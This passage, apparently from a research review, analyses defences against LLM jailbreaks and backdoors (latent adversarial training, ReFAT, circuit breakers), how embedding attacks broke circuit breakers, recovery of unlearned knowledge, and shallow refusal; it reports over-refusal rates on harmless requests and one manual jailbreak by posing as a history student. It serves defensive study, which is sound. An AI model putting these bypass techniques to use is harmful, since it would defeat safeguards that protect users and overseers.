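$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \hat{y}_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^*),\, y_i\big).$$

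Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted version as a way to prepare models for unforeseen inputs, not as a defense against attackers who can alter hidden layers. LAT improved an image classifier's trade-off between accuracy and robustness by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, when the classifier faced 18 kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage over embedding-space training was only 1.1%.

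They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, and then tried to remove the effect of the undesirable text by training on desirable text alone. LAT did as well as embedding-space training on one dataset and better on the other. They measured the probability the model assigned to each kind of text and didn't test any jailbreaks, so these results provide little evidence about refusal.

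### Targeted training against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues applied targeted LAT to jailbreaks. Their attacker perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each within its own limit, to make a harmful reply likely and a refusal unlikely. They then train the model to do the reverse. They added this method to embedding-space training like Xhonneux and colleagues', and to refusal training, which also trains the model toward refusals and away from harmful replies but without perturbations. On Llama-3-8B, a further penalty kept the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's.

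| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ASR, plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| ASR, prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| ASR, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| ASR, many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

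(A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.)

Refusal training alone lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding LAT's perturbations lowered it to 0.9%. Refusal training accounts for 84% of the total percentage-point reduction for both GCG and prefilling. The perturbations mattered most against PAIR, which refusal training alone had made slightly more successful. They also seem to have caused the 2.5-point drop on MMLU, since refusal training alone did not lower the score.

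The last column combines two kinds of perturbation, and Sheshadri and colleagues have no Llama-3 model trained with only one of them. They did compare single and combined perturbations on Llama 2, where adding LAT to embedding-space training gave the best average robustness. Both versions took little compute. Training with both perturbations needed about nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 also used about 36 times as many GPU-hours as training with both perturbations.

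Sheshadri and colleagues used a GPT-4o-based judge to identify successful attacks. After reading some of the replies, they estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" were false positives. The true success rates may therefore be lower for every version, and differences of a few points are hard to interpret. The HarmBench judge gave similar overall trends.

The researchers also tried to jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand. They found it relatively difficult, but succeeded by posing as a school history student, asking about the history of an improvised weapon, and then asking how people make one. This is an ordinary rewording of a request, which LAT should in theory cover. The researchers offer no evidence that LAT removes the harmful capability, and say their results support that hypothesis but don't confirm it.

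### Backdoors

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd keyword. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily train the behaviour away, because the model behaves well on every prompt they try. If perturbing the residual stream can produce the behaviour without the trigger, the developer can use that perturbation to train against it.

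Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors. Each model answers harmful requests when given the right keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models as if they didn't know the keyword but knew roughly what the bad replies would be like. They ran DPO with and without LAT, and scored the replies with a reward model that rates safer ones higher.

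DPO alone did little to improve the models' replies when their triggers were present. One model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO, and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Another scored −10.1, −4.3 and 2.5. Adding LAT left the replies without a trigger about as good as with DPO alone.

On this evidence, Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, named after an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor instead of removing it. That claim goes somewhat too far, because after LAT one of the five models still scored about 0.0 with its trigger and 3.9 without it. When training also used a red team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers, all five models still scored lower with the real trigger than without it, though for most of them the difference was under one point.

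Removing a backdoor may also require knowing roughly what it does. Casper and colleagues planted backdoors that made Llama 2 produce nonsense strings, and their attack was untargeted, so it did not search for that behavior specifically. LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on the other. With some settings, both methods, and even random perturbations, entrenched a backdoor instead of removing it.

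### Removing the refusal direction during training

LAT has to search for a new perturbation for every batch. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, skip the search and remove the refusal direction instead. Their method, ReFAT, computes the direction at each layer with Arditi and colleagues' difference of means, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. For some of the harmful requests in each batch, it removes that direction at every layer and trains the model to refuse regardless. Because the direction moves as the weights change, ReFAT recomputes it every four updates. With $p$ as the probability of removal and $H$ as the residual stream, the loss on harmful requests is

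$$-\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H \text{ without } r)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big],$$

and a further term trains the model to answer harmless requests normally.

The method makes sense if jailbreaks usually work by suppressing the refusal direction, and Yu and colleagues present evidence that they do. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all moved the average residual stream against this direction, much more than expected by chance. When they reset the component along this direction to its usual value for plain harmful requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working.

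The second result is weaker than it seems, because Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse even harmless requests by adding this direction. Restoring it might therefore stop any jailbreak, including one that worked in some other way. Making the same change on harmless requests would show whether the change simply forces a refusal.

Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, so searching for a worse one would add little. They tested this by comparing the refusal direction with 99 random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, even the best of 99 random vectors would typically have only about 4% of its length along any given direction, so the refusal direction could easily have a larger effect than any of them and still be far from the worst case. A perturbation found by gradient descent would have been the right comparison. The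 printed formulas add the direction rather than subtracting it, and they divide one log-probability by another, which gives a likely refusal a low safety score. These are probably notation errors, but they make the result hard to check.

ReFAT nevertheless did well as a training method. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three judges, and the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

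| Version | MMLU | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Passes, forward / backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Refusal training | 65.0% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| CAT | 65.0% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 63.8% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 65.2% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT was the best of these against PAIR and slightly worse than CAT and LAT against GCG. On Mistral 7B, it beat CAT against both attacks, with PAIR succeeding 21.8% of the time against ReFAT and 45.7% against CAT. ReFAT also needed far less computation than the other adversarial methods, adding only half a forward pass per step to plain refusal training. Yu and colleagues report that it takes about 1,700 times less computation than R2D2. They say they count both forward and backward passes, but that ratio holds only for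 forward passes. Counting both, ReFAT takes about 1,000 times less computation than R2D2 and nearly 9 times less than CAT and LAT.

The LAT row comes from an outside test of the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The model's ASR under PAIR was 20.7%, compared with 3.3% in their own test, although the original model's rate was also much higher in the outside test. More surprisingly, LAT had little effect when the attacker removed the refusal direction, even though this is an attack on the residual stream. LAT trains against limited perturbations at four layers, whereas this attack changes every layer by as much as needed. As with CAT, robustness didn't extend far beyond the training radius.

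Refusal training did nothing against GCG in this table, but accounted for most of the improvement in Sheshadri and colleagues' table. This is probably because the two papers use the same name for different baselines. Sheshadri and colleagues' version also lowers the probability of harmful replies, while the version here only raises the probability of refusals.

ReFAT's 10.4% in the fifth column comes from the attack it trained on. Under that attack, the model often still began in the friendly tone that the original model used before complying, but then declined. Yu and colleagues did not try an optimised attack on the embeddings or the residual stream, which could search for the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Some GCG suffixes still worked, often by getting the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless instructions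 they used to compute the direction were not varied enough.

### Circuit breakers

LAT and ReFAT are designed to preserve refusal under attack. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead try to make the model unable to continue once it has started to write something harmful. They reason that an attacker may get past refusal in countless ways, but every successful attack must produce the internal states that generate harmful text. If training disrupts those states, the developer doesn't need to anticipate the attacks.

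Their method, Representation Rerouting, uses a frozen copy of the original model and involves no attacker at all. Both models read the same harmful text. Let $h_0$ be the original's hidden vector and $h_\theta$ the vector in the model under training. The rerouting loss is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h_0 \cdot h_\theta}{\|h_0\|\,\|h_\theta\|}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|h_0 - h_\theta\|_2.$$

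If $h_0 = (3, 4)$, the rerouting loss starts at 1 and reaches 0 when training has turned the vector to $(4, -3)$, at right angles to the original. Turning it further does not lower the loss. The second loss applies to harmless conversations and keeps their vectors where they were. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weights on the two losses.

Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so it would seldom reach the internal states that Zou and colleagues want to disrupt. They therefore delete the requests from the training data and keep only the harmful answers, which the model processes as if it had already complied.

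They tested the result against attacks that it had not trained on, including one on the input embeddings and one on the hidden representations.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, before → after | Llama 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Input embeddings | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
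| Hidden representations | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% |

Schwinn and colleagues later described these success rates as nearly zero, which is roughly right for Llama 3 but too low for Mistral. The results were still remarkable, because the defence seemed to withstand attackers who could directly change the model's internal representations, and it lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score only from 8.05 to 8.00.

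### How the defence failed

The embedding attack's low success rate was suspicious. In image classification, an attack with no limit on its size should always succeed, and when a defence appears to stop one, the attack was usually badly optimised. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made this argument in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, published a month after the defence, and then reran the attack using the defenders' code.

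They made three changes to the original attack without tuning any of them. One replaced plain gradient descent, which was very sensitive to step size, with signed steps. Another changed the starting text from a row of identical letters to a meaningful sentence, because the models often wrote the affirmative opening and then went on repeating the letter. The new starting text fixed this. These two changes together raised the attack success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3.

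For the third change, Schwinn and Geisler collected 20 replies during each attack and counted a request as broken if any of them was harmful. This raised the ASR to 100% on both models. The change makes the attack more thorough but also the measure more lenient, so the fair comparison with the original 9.6% is 51.7%. The same procedure scored 100% on undefended versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler give no single-reply figures for those models, so circuit breakers may still offer some protection that doesn't show up in the 20-reply results.

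Judge errors are unlikely to explain the result. In a manual check of 20 replies, Schwinn and Geisler found one false positive, though other replies to the same request were clearly harmful. Of 20 replies that the judge had rated harmless, three were harmful.

The longer version of the attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* also reached 100%. It used 2,000 steps, compared with the 200 that Schwinn and colleagues used for their other models. However, the first re-evaluation collected its 20 replies at intervals of five steps, which suggests a run of only about 100. The better optimiser and starting point, together with the repeated replies, were apparently enough to defeat circuit breakers without a longer run.

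Zou and colleagues partly anticipated the objection by calling the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model", and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for proprietary models. The text attacks in *Soft Prompt Threats* failed on every request against the Llama 3 version, so the defence may be quite useful where users can only send text. But Zou and colleagues had presented the embedding and hidden-layer attacks as stand-ins for the worst an attacker could do, and used their low success rates as evidence of robustness. That evidence holds only if the attacks are close to the worst case.

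An attack can fail even when the model is not robust, so Schwinn and Geisler suggest using unbounded embedding attacks as a sanity check on the evaluation. If one fails, researchers should first suspect their optimiser. The main jailbreak tests of LAT and ReFAT included no such attack, so their low ASRs are evidence of robustness to text attacks and, in ReFAT's case, to one specific change in the residual stream. Xhonneux and colleagues drove the loss to zero on every embedding-trained model once they removed the limit on perturbation size, and there is little reason to expect LAT and ReFAT models to be different.

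### Newer comparisons

Later tests of LAT have mostly examined how much it reduces a model's usefulness. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared it with circuit breakers and with their own steering-based defence, CC-Delta. CC-Delta compares the activations for a harmful request on its own with those for the same words inside a jailbreak. A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into features, and a statistical test picks out the features that the jailbreak consistently shifts. While the model runs, CC-Delta shifts them back, which amounts to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream.

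On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT was about as safe as CC-Delta but noticeably less useful. On two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-7B, LAT reached a higher level of safety than CC-Delta could, though developers can adjust CC-Delta's strength after training, but not LAT's. LAT also had about twice as much training data. The comparison used only text attacks.

Circuit breakers scored close to zero on fluency for every model except Llama-3.1, but Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are supposed to make the model incoherent. They then averaged this score with two ordinary measures of ability to get each model's overall usefulness. The low result is therefore partly due to the defence working as designed, and is little evidence of how the model would answer a harmless question.

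In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) kept LAT's perturbations but replaced the harmful requests with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, all expressing undesirable traits, such as "I insult people". The attacker perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers to make the model agree with the statement, and the model trains to disagree. On Qwen3-8B, this brought the ASR close to zero for plain requests and five text attacks, with little loss on standard benchmarks. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary LAT was slightly better against some of the attacks.

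The paper argues that its method generalises better, on the grounds that LAT trains on HarmBench, the benchmark used to test both methods. That doesn't match the account by Sheshadri and colleagues, who generated their own requests using examples from AdvBench. Merzouk and colleagues also stopped training their LAT baseline as soon as its usefulness began to fall, which they acknowledge makes it look more vulnerable than in the original work.

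The proposed explanation, that good character and avoidance of harm share some internal structure, is also in doubt. Training with the answers reversed, so that the model endorses the bad traits and rejects the good ones, eventually lowered the attack success rate (ASR) too. So did training with random answers and training on traits unrelated to safety. These versions damaged the models' abilities much more, and a badly damaged model may fail to give harmful answers because it can't answer well at all. Choosing the right statements seems to limit the damage, but ASR also falls without them.

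Merzouk and colleagues also tested over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound toxic. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the personality-trained version refused 66%, and a version trained with ordinary LAT to a comparable ASR refused 99%. By contrast, the LAT-trained Llama-3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests in the original paper and 98% of XSTest requests in the test by Yu and colleagues. The models differ, and OR-Bench-Hard is difficult enough that even the original Qwen3-8B refused about half the requests. Yu and colleagues also scored XSTest with judges built to detect harmful output, which may not recognise refusals reliably. A developer considering LAT would need to measure over-refusal on the model in question, using harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones.

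## What the attacks show about safety training

Sheshadri and colleagues developed targeted LAT because they think ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful capabilities and leaves them in the model. They cite work by Jain and colleagues that likens fine-tuning to a wrapper around a stable set of abilities. Continuous attacks seem to support this view, by an argument with two premises:

1. Under a perturbation, an aligned model writes harmful content that it would otherwise withhold.
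2. The perturbation did not supply that content.
3. So the model still held it, and safety training had suppressed it without removing it.

This conclusion is not very surprising for refusal training, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and nothing in the training pushes it to forget the answer. Developers who want a model to lose knowledge use other methods, known as unlearning. If the same conclusion held after unlearning, it would mean that the unlearning had failed.

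The first premise is doubtful because jailbreak judges rarely check accuracy, so a successful attack may reveal little about what the model knows. The second is more doubtful because vectors can carry a lot of information.

### How much the vectors can carry

Fort's attacks made models recite more than 100 random tokens from a single perturbed vector. A vector can hold more ordinary text, because the model can predict part of it unaided and the vector only has to supply the rest. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) optimised one input vector to make a frozen model reproduce a given passage of up to 1,568 tokens. With sixteen vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

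An attacker could therefore store a complete set of instructions in a few appended vectors, and the model would simply output them. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how this weakens the suppression argument. Its attack extracted the information that unlearning was supposed to remove from base, fine-tuned and unlearned models, so an auditor could not use the attack's success to tell which kind of model they had. A single soft token also made a model produce 150 random characters, which must have come from the attack's target text.

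Capacity matters only if the answer gets into the vectors, though. The optimiser computes them from the model's weights $\theta$, the request $x$, the target $\hat{y}$ and a starting point $s$:

$$v = A(\theta, x, \hat{y}, s).$$

If the request, the target and the starting point don't contain the answer, any information about it in $v$ came from the weights. A target such as "Sure, here is a guide" doesn't specify what the guide should contain. The random strings show that an attack can supply an answer when its target includes one. This is a serious problem for an auditor who uses the forgotten text itself as the target, but a much smaller one for an attack that targets only an affirmative opening.

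The one loophole is that someone who knows the answer can run many attacks and keep the reply that happens to be right. Choosing among $N$ replies adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 6.6 bits for 100 replies. Specifying one token from a list of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so selection alone is unlikely to produce a rare name, but it could easily produce a correct yes or no, or an answer the model would guess fairly often.

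A second control is to test a perturbation on new requests, and the universal attacks succeeded on over 90% of held-out HarmBench behaviours. Fine-tuning gives similar evidence. After Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 examples from a red-teaming dataset, it complied with 88.8% of the held-out behaviours. Neither result shows that the replies were accurate.

Another test would be whether the attacked model can use what it produces. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that prefixes crammed with text lose downstream capability, so a model can recite a passage from a vector but do little else with it. If an attacked model can rephrase its answer or apply it to a new case, it is probably not just reading out the vector.

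### Recovering forgotten answers

Unlearning experiments test the argument better than jailbreaks do because the answers can be checked. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The training fine-tuned the model on text that replaced details specific to the books with generic alternatives. For the attack, GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, along with affirmative openings that didn't include the answer. A reply counted as correct if it contained the right keyword.

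When asked for the name of Hagrid's giant spider, the unlearned model made up a series of books and called the spider "Sprinkles". Under attack, it rambled before giving the right name, Aragog. The table shows how often each method got a correct answer.

| Model and method | Correct answers | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, no attack | 34.5% | One reply |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 3.6% | One reply |
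| Unlearned, two earlier attacks that read intermediate layers | 7.2% and 9.0% | Any hit |
| Unlearned, individual embedding attack | 25.5% | Any hit during the run |
| Unlearned, universal embedding attack | 30.9% | Any hit during the run |
| Unlearned, repeated sampling without perturbation | 27.8% | Any hit in 100 samples |
| Unlearned, embedding attack and sampling combined | 38.2% | Any hit |

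The unlearned model answered 2 of the 55 questions correctly, the universal attack raised this to 17 (30.9%), and the original model answered 19. Schwinn and colleagues describe the attacked model's accuracy as close to the original's, but the original had only one try per question, while the attack had 20 according to the paper's main text and 100 according to its appendix. They also report that decoding the intermediate layers as well as the final output raised the success rate in every experiment, and the 30.9% probably includes those extra replies. The combined method scored higher than the original model, which is hard to explain unless the extra tries account for a good part of the score.

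The sampling result is the most informative in the table. Asking the unlearned model each question 100 times, with more randomness than usual, scored 27.8% without any perturbation. (This matches 15 out of 54 questions, but no whole number out of 55.) The universal attack gained only about two questions over sampling, which is rather weak evidence for the power of embedding attacks. But the sampling result supports the argument that unlearning suppressed the answers rather than removing them, because sampling adds no vectors that could contain an answer.

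How much does it help? If every question had the same chance of a correct reply, a chance of 0.33% per sample would be enough:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0033)^{100} \approx 0.28.$$

A model not trained on the Harry Potter books would produce a name like Aragog far less than 0.33% of the time, but it could easily reach that rate on a question with only a few plausible answers. Running the same 100 samples on such a model would distinguish the two cases, but Schwinn and colleagues don't report doing this.

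Other results make it unlikely that the vectors contained the answers. More vectors should then have helped, but the universal attack fell from 30.9% with one or five vectors to 25.5% with twenty, and the individual attack fell from 25.5% with one to 20% with twenty. Larger perturbations were also associated with less fluent replies and fewer correct ones. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the attack becomes very good at producing the opening but damages whatever follows. One perturbation shared by all the questions also did better than a separate one for each, whereas separate ones should have done better if each had to store its own answer.

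They also fitted universal perturbations on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. Fitting a single vector on a quarter of the questions gave the best result, 28.6%, or 12 correct answers out of about 42. Counting only the model's final output, the figure was 23.8%. But these are the best of 12 settings. In the worst, with half of the questions held out and five or twenty vectors, the final output was right on only 2 of about 28 (7.1%), hardly better than with no attack. The control supports the second premise, but the strength of that support depends on a handful of questions.

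The TOFU benchmark consists of facts about fictitious subjects, so a model can't have learned them in pretraining. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on these facts and then made it unlearn 1% of them by two methods, gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the text it should forget, and a variant called gradient difference. The attack's target was always "Sure, the answer is", and they scored replies by word overlap with the correct answer.

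| Unlearning method | No attack | Individual attacks | Universal attacks | Universal, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

The overlap nearly doubled, and almost all of the gain carried over to questions that the attacker hadn't used. (The appendix gives the best held-out score as 0.41 in its text but 0.52 in its table.) However, overlap is a loose measure, since a reply can share many ordinary words with the right answer and still get the fact wrong. The paper also defines the score as the minimum over several replies, although a cumulative measure of what an attack can recover would normally take the maximum. Schwinn and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, which is the same attack on a Llama 2 that never saw the facts. If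 that model also scored 0.5, the attack would have recovered the style of the answers but none of their content.

Together, the two experiments make it likely that these unlearning methods left a good deal of knowledge in the models. But the claim that the attacks recover nearly all of it depends on an uneven comparison.

### LAT and unlearning

If unlearning fails because it only suppresses knowledge, training under perturbation might remove more of it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by adding latent adversarial training (LAT) to several unlearning methods. During training, the attacker perturbs the residual stream to make the model produce the text it should forget, and the model is trained to forget that text despite the perturbation.

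The Harry Potter test measured how familiar the model still seemed with the books. When the prompt included a summary of them, the original Llama 2 scored 0.575. Unlearning reduced this to 0.116, and unlearning with latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced it to 0.039. LAT also lowered familiarity when the questions were in Spanish or the prompts included jailbreaks, but it lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

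They then had Zephyr 7B unlearn potentially dangerous material on biology and computer security, and gave it multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. To see whether the knowledge was gone, they trained the model repeatedly on just two examples of the unlearned text, for up to 20 steps, and tested it again. The table shows two of the comparisons. RMU, the other unlearning method, scrambles the model's activations on the unlearned material at one layer.

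| Method | Questions | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining on two examples | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | Biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 80% |
| RMU | Security | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 45% |
| RMU with LAT | Security | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 35% |

Two passages of text can't contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so the held-out argument applies here too, with fine-tuning in place of a perturbation. Gradient ascent had removed almost nothing. Its LAT version scored close to chance after unlearning and would have passed an ordinary test, yet 20 training steps brought most of the knowledge back. Across all the experiments, retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it.

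LAT therefore made the knowledge harder to recover but didn't remove it. Sheshadri and colleagues' main tests include no embedding-space or residual-stream attacks on the unlearned models, so they don't measure how well LAT protects against the kind of perturbation used in its training.

### How deep refusal goes

The suppression argument doesn't explain why safety training is so easy to bypass. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) proposes that this is because safety training changes a model's behaviour mostly over the first few tokens of the reply. After those tokens, the aligned model behaves much like its base model.

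They tested this on Gemma and Llama 2 models by making the aligned and base versions read the same harmful reply $\hat{y}$ and comparing their predictions at each token:

$$D_t = \sum_k p_{\text{aligned}}(k \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(k \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(k \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the first token can only be "Sorry" or "Sure". If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, then $D_1$ is about 2.0. If the twentieth token also has two options, and the aligned model gives them 60% and 40% while the base model gives them 55% and 45%, then $D_{20}$ is about 0.005. Shallow alignment means $D_t$ is large at the beginning and small everywhere else.

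A plausible cause is that refusals are predictable once they have begun. A base model that has already written "Sorry, I can't" can finish the sentence without safety training, so nearly all of the training signal falls on the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes shallow alignment to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. It adds that the same tendency should create weaknesses that don't depend on the opening.

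The hypothesis fits the success of prefilling and of attacks that aim only at an affirmative opening. It also fits the early changes in token probabilities that Xiong and colleagues measured in steered models, using the same KL test. But it is incomplete, because some replies that open compliantly turn back into refusals partway through, which wouldn't happen if a model's safety depended entirely on its first few tokens.

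The model also continues to detect harm while it writes a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply and examined the hidden states there. The longer the harmful reply had run, the more clearly those states separated harmful content from harmless. The model apparently detected the harm more and more clearly but kept writing. So the link from detecting harm to refusing is shallow, though the detection itself goes deeper.

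How shallow that link is depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly two training methods suppress the tokens of unsafe replies, at every position up to the 128th. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for a version that trains in stages, so even standard DPO has some effect well past the opening. The staged version also resisted prefilling better, as Qi and colleagues' account predicts.

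Another way to avoid depending on the opening is to have the model assess a request before answering. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model this way and finds that the divergence is spread over the assessment, peaking near the decision, with little afterwards. The paper concludes that this removes the single point of attack. I doubt this holds against an attacker who can edit vectors, because in the paper's own experiments, overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on which decision was written in. An attacker could therefore target the decision instead of the first word. That attack might be less reliable, though, because training also made the reply after the decision harder to change.

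### Depth in layers instead of tokens

Qi and colleagues note that safety might have kinds of depth other than position in the reply. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied one of these: how refusal is spread across a network's layers and components. They trained three base models to refuse, using three methods on each: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that reason about the request before deciding, and ORPO, which like DPO learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

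| Model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
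| Qwen3-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The methods also produced different refusal directions. Those from plain fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the first two peaked in the middle or later layers and then declined, while the direction from reasoning grew gradually through the network.

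Nguyen and colleagues then copied activations between harmful and harmless prompts to see which components affect refusal. In Llama with plain fine-tuning, the largest effect came from a single attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. With reasoning, the largest effect came from the feed-forward part of layer 31 and was nearly three times as large, so reasoning did not clearly make the effect less concentrated. The effect was diffuse only with ORPO. Some of these rankings are unreliable, since the order of components in Gemma changed a good deal for both plain fine-tuning and ORPO when the researchers resampled the prompts.

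This is indirect evidence for the hypothesis about tokens. A model's refusal could be spread over many layers and still depend entirely on the first word, or it could depend on one component that acts at every position. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure divergence by position. Their most relevant finding is that plain fine-tuning left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to a group of attacks including one called "happy to help", while the other two methods protected them better. They attribute this to the role of attention heads, but shallow training would also explain it if that attack works by dictating a cheerful opening.

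The comparison shows that "safety training" is too broad a category for a general claim about depth. Three methods gave the same base models quite different refusal mechanisms and attack success rates. Differences in training data may explain part of this variation. ORPO needs paired replies, so it used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while the other two methods used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones.

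Other groups have found refusal concentrated in very few parts of a model. Nguyen and colleagues cite papers that attribute it to 50 attention heads in Llama models or to 5% of neurons, and one in which changing a single neuron was enough to bypass it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions against concluding from such findings that safety is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model. Locating some of the machinery for refusal shows that this part is modular, but the training may have changed other parts too.

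### The general-fragility objection

A critic can accept most of this and still argue that the attacks reveal nothing specific to safety. Every neural network that researchers have attacked with a large enough optimised perturbation has failed. Such an attack can make an image classifier label a bus an ostrich, and nobody takes the error as evidence that the classifier had been suppressing that label. Fort made language models such as Pythia, which had no refusal training, output random strings. His explanation, which is based on dimensions, does not depend on safety. An attacker with the same freedom could presumably make a model deny that Paris is in France.

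If an attack would succeed whatever the model was like, its success can't tell us what the model is like. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that safety training is unusually superficial. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid H)}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

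If an unbounded attack succeeds 99% of the time when $H$ is true and 98% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, and we learn almost nothing about $H$ from a success. On this reading, the 100% success rates that look most damaging are the least informative results in the literature.

I think the objection is right about those figures, but it doesn't affect the claim that models keep the knowledge. That claim depends on what a model outputs once it complies. General fragility can explain why a model stops refusing, but not how it produces a correct answer. Suppose an attacked model names Hagrid's spider, Aragog, 30% of the time if it still holds the fact and 1% of the time if it doesn't. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model holds the fact by 30.

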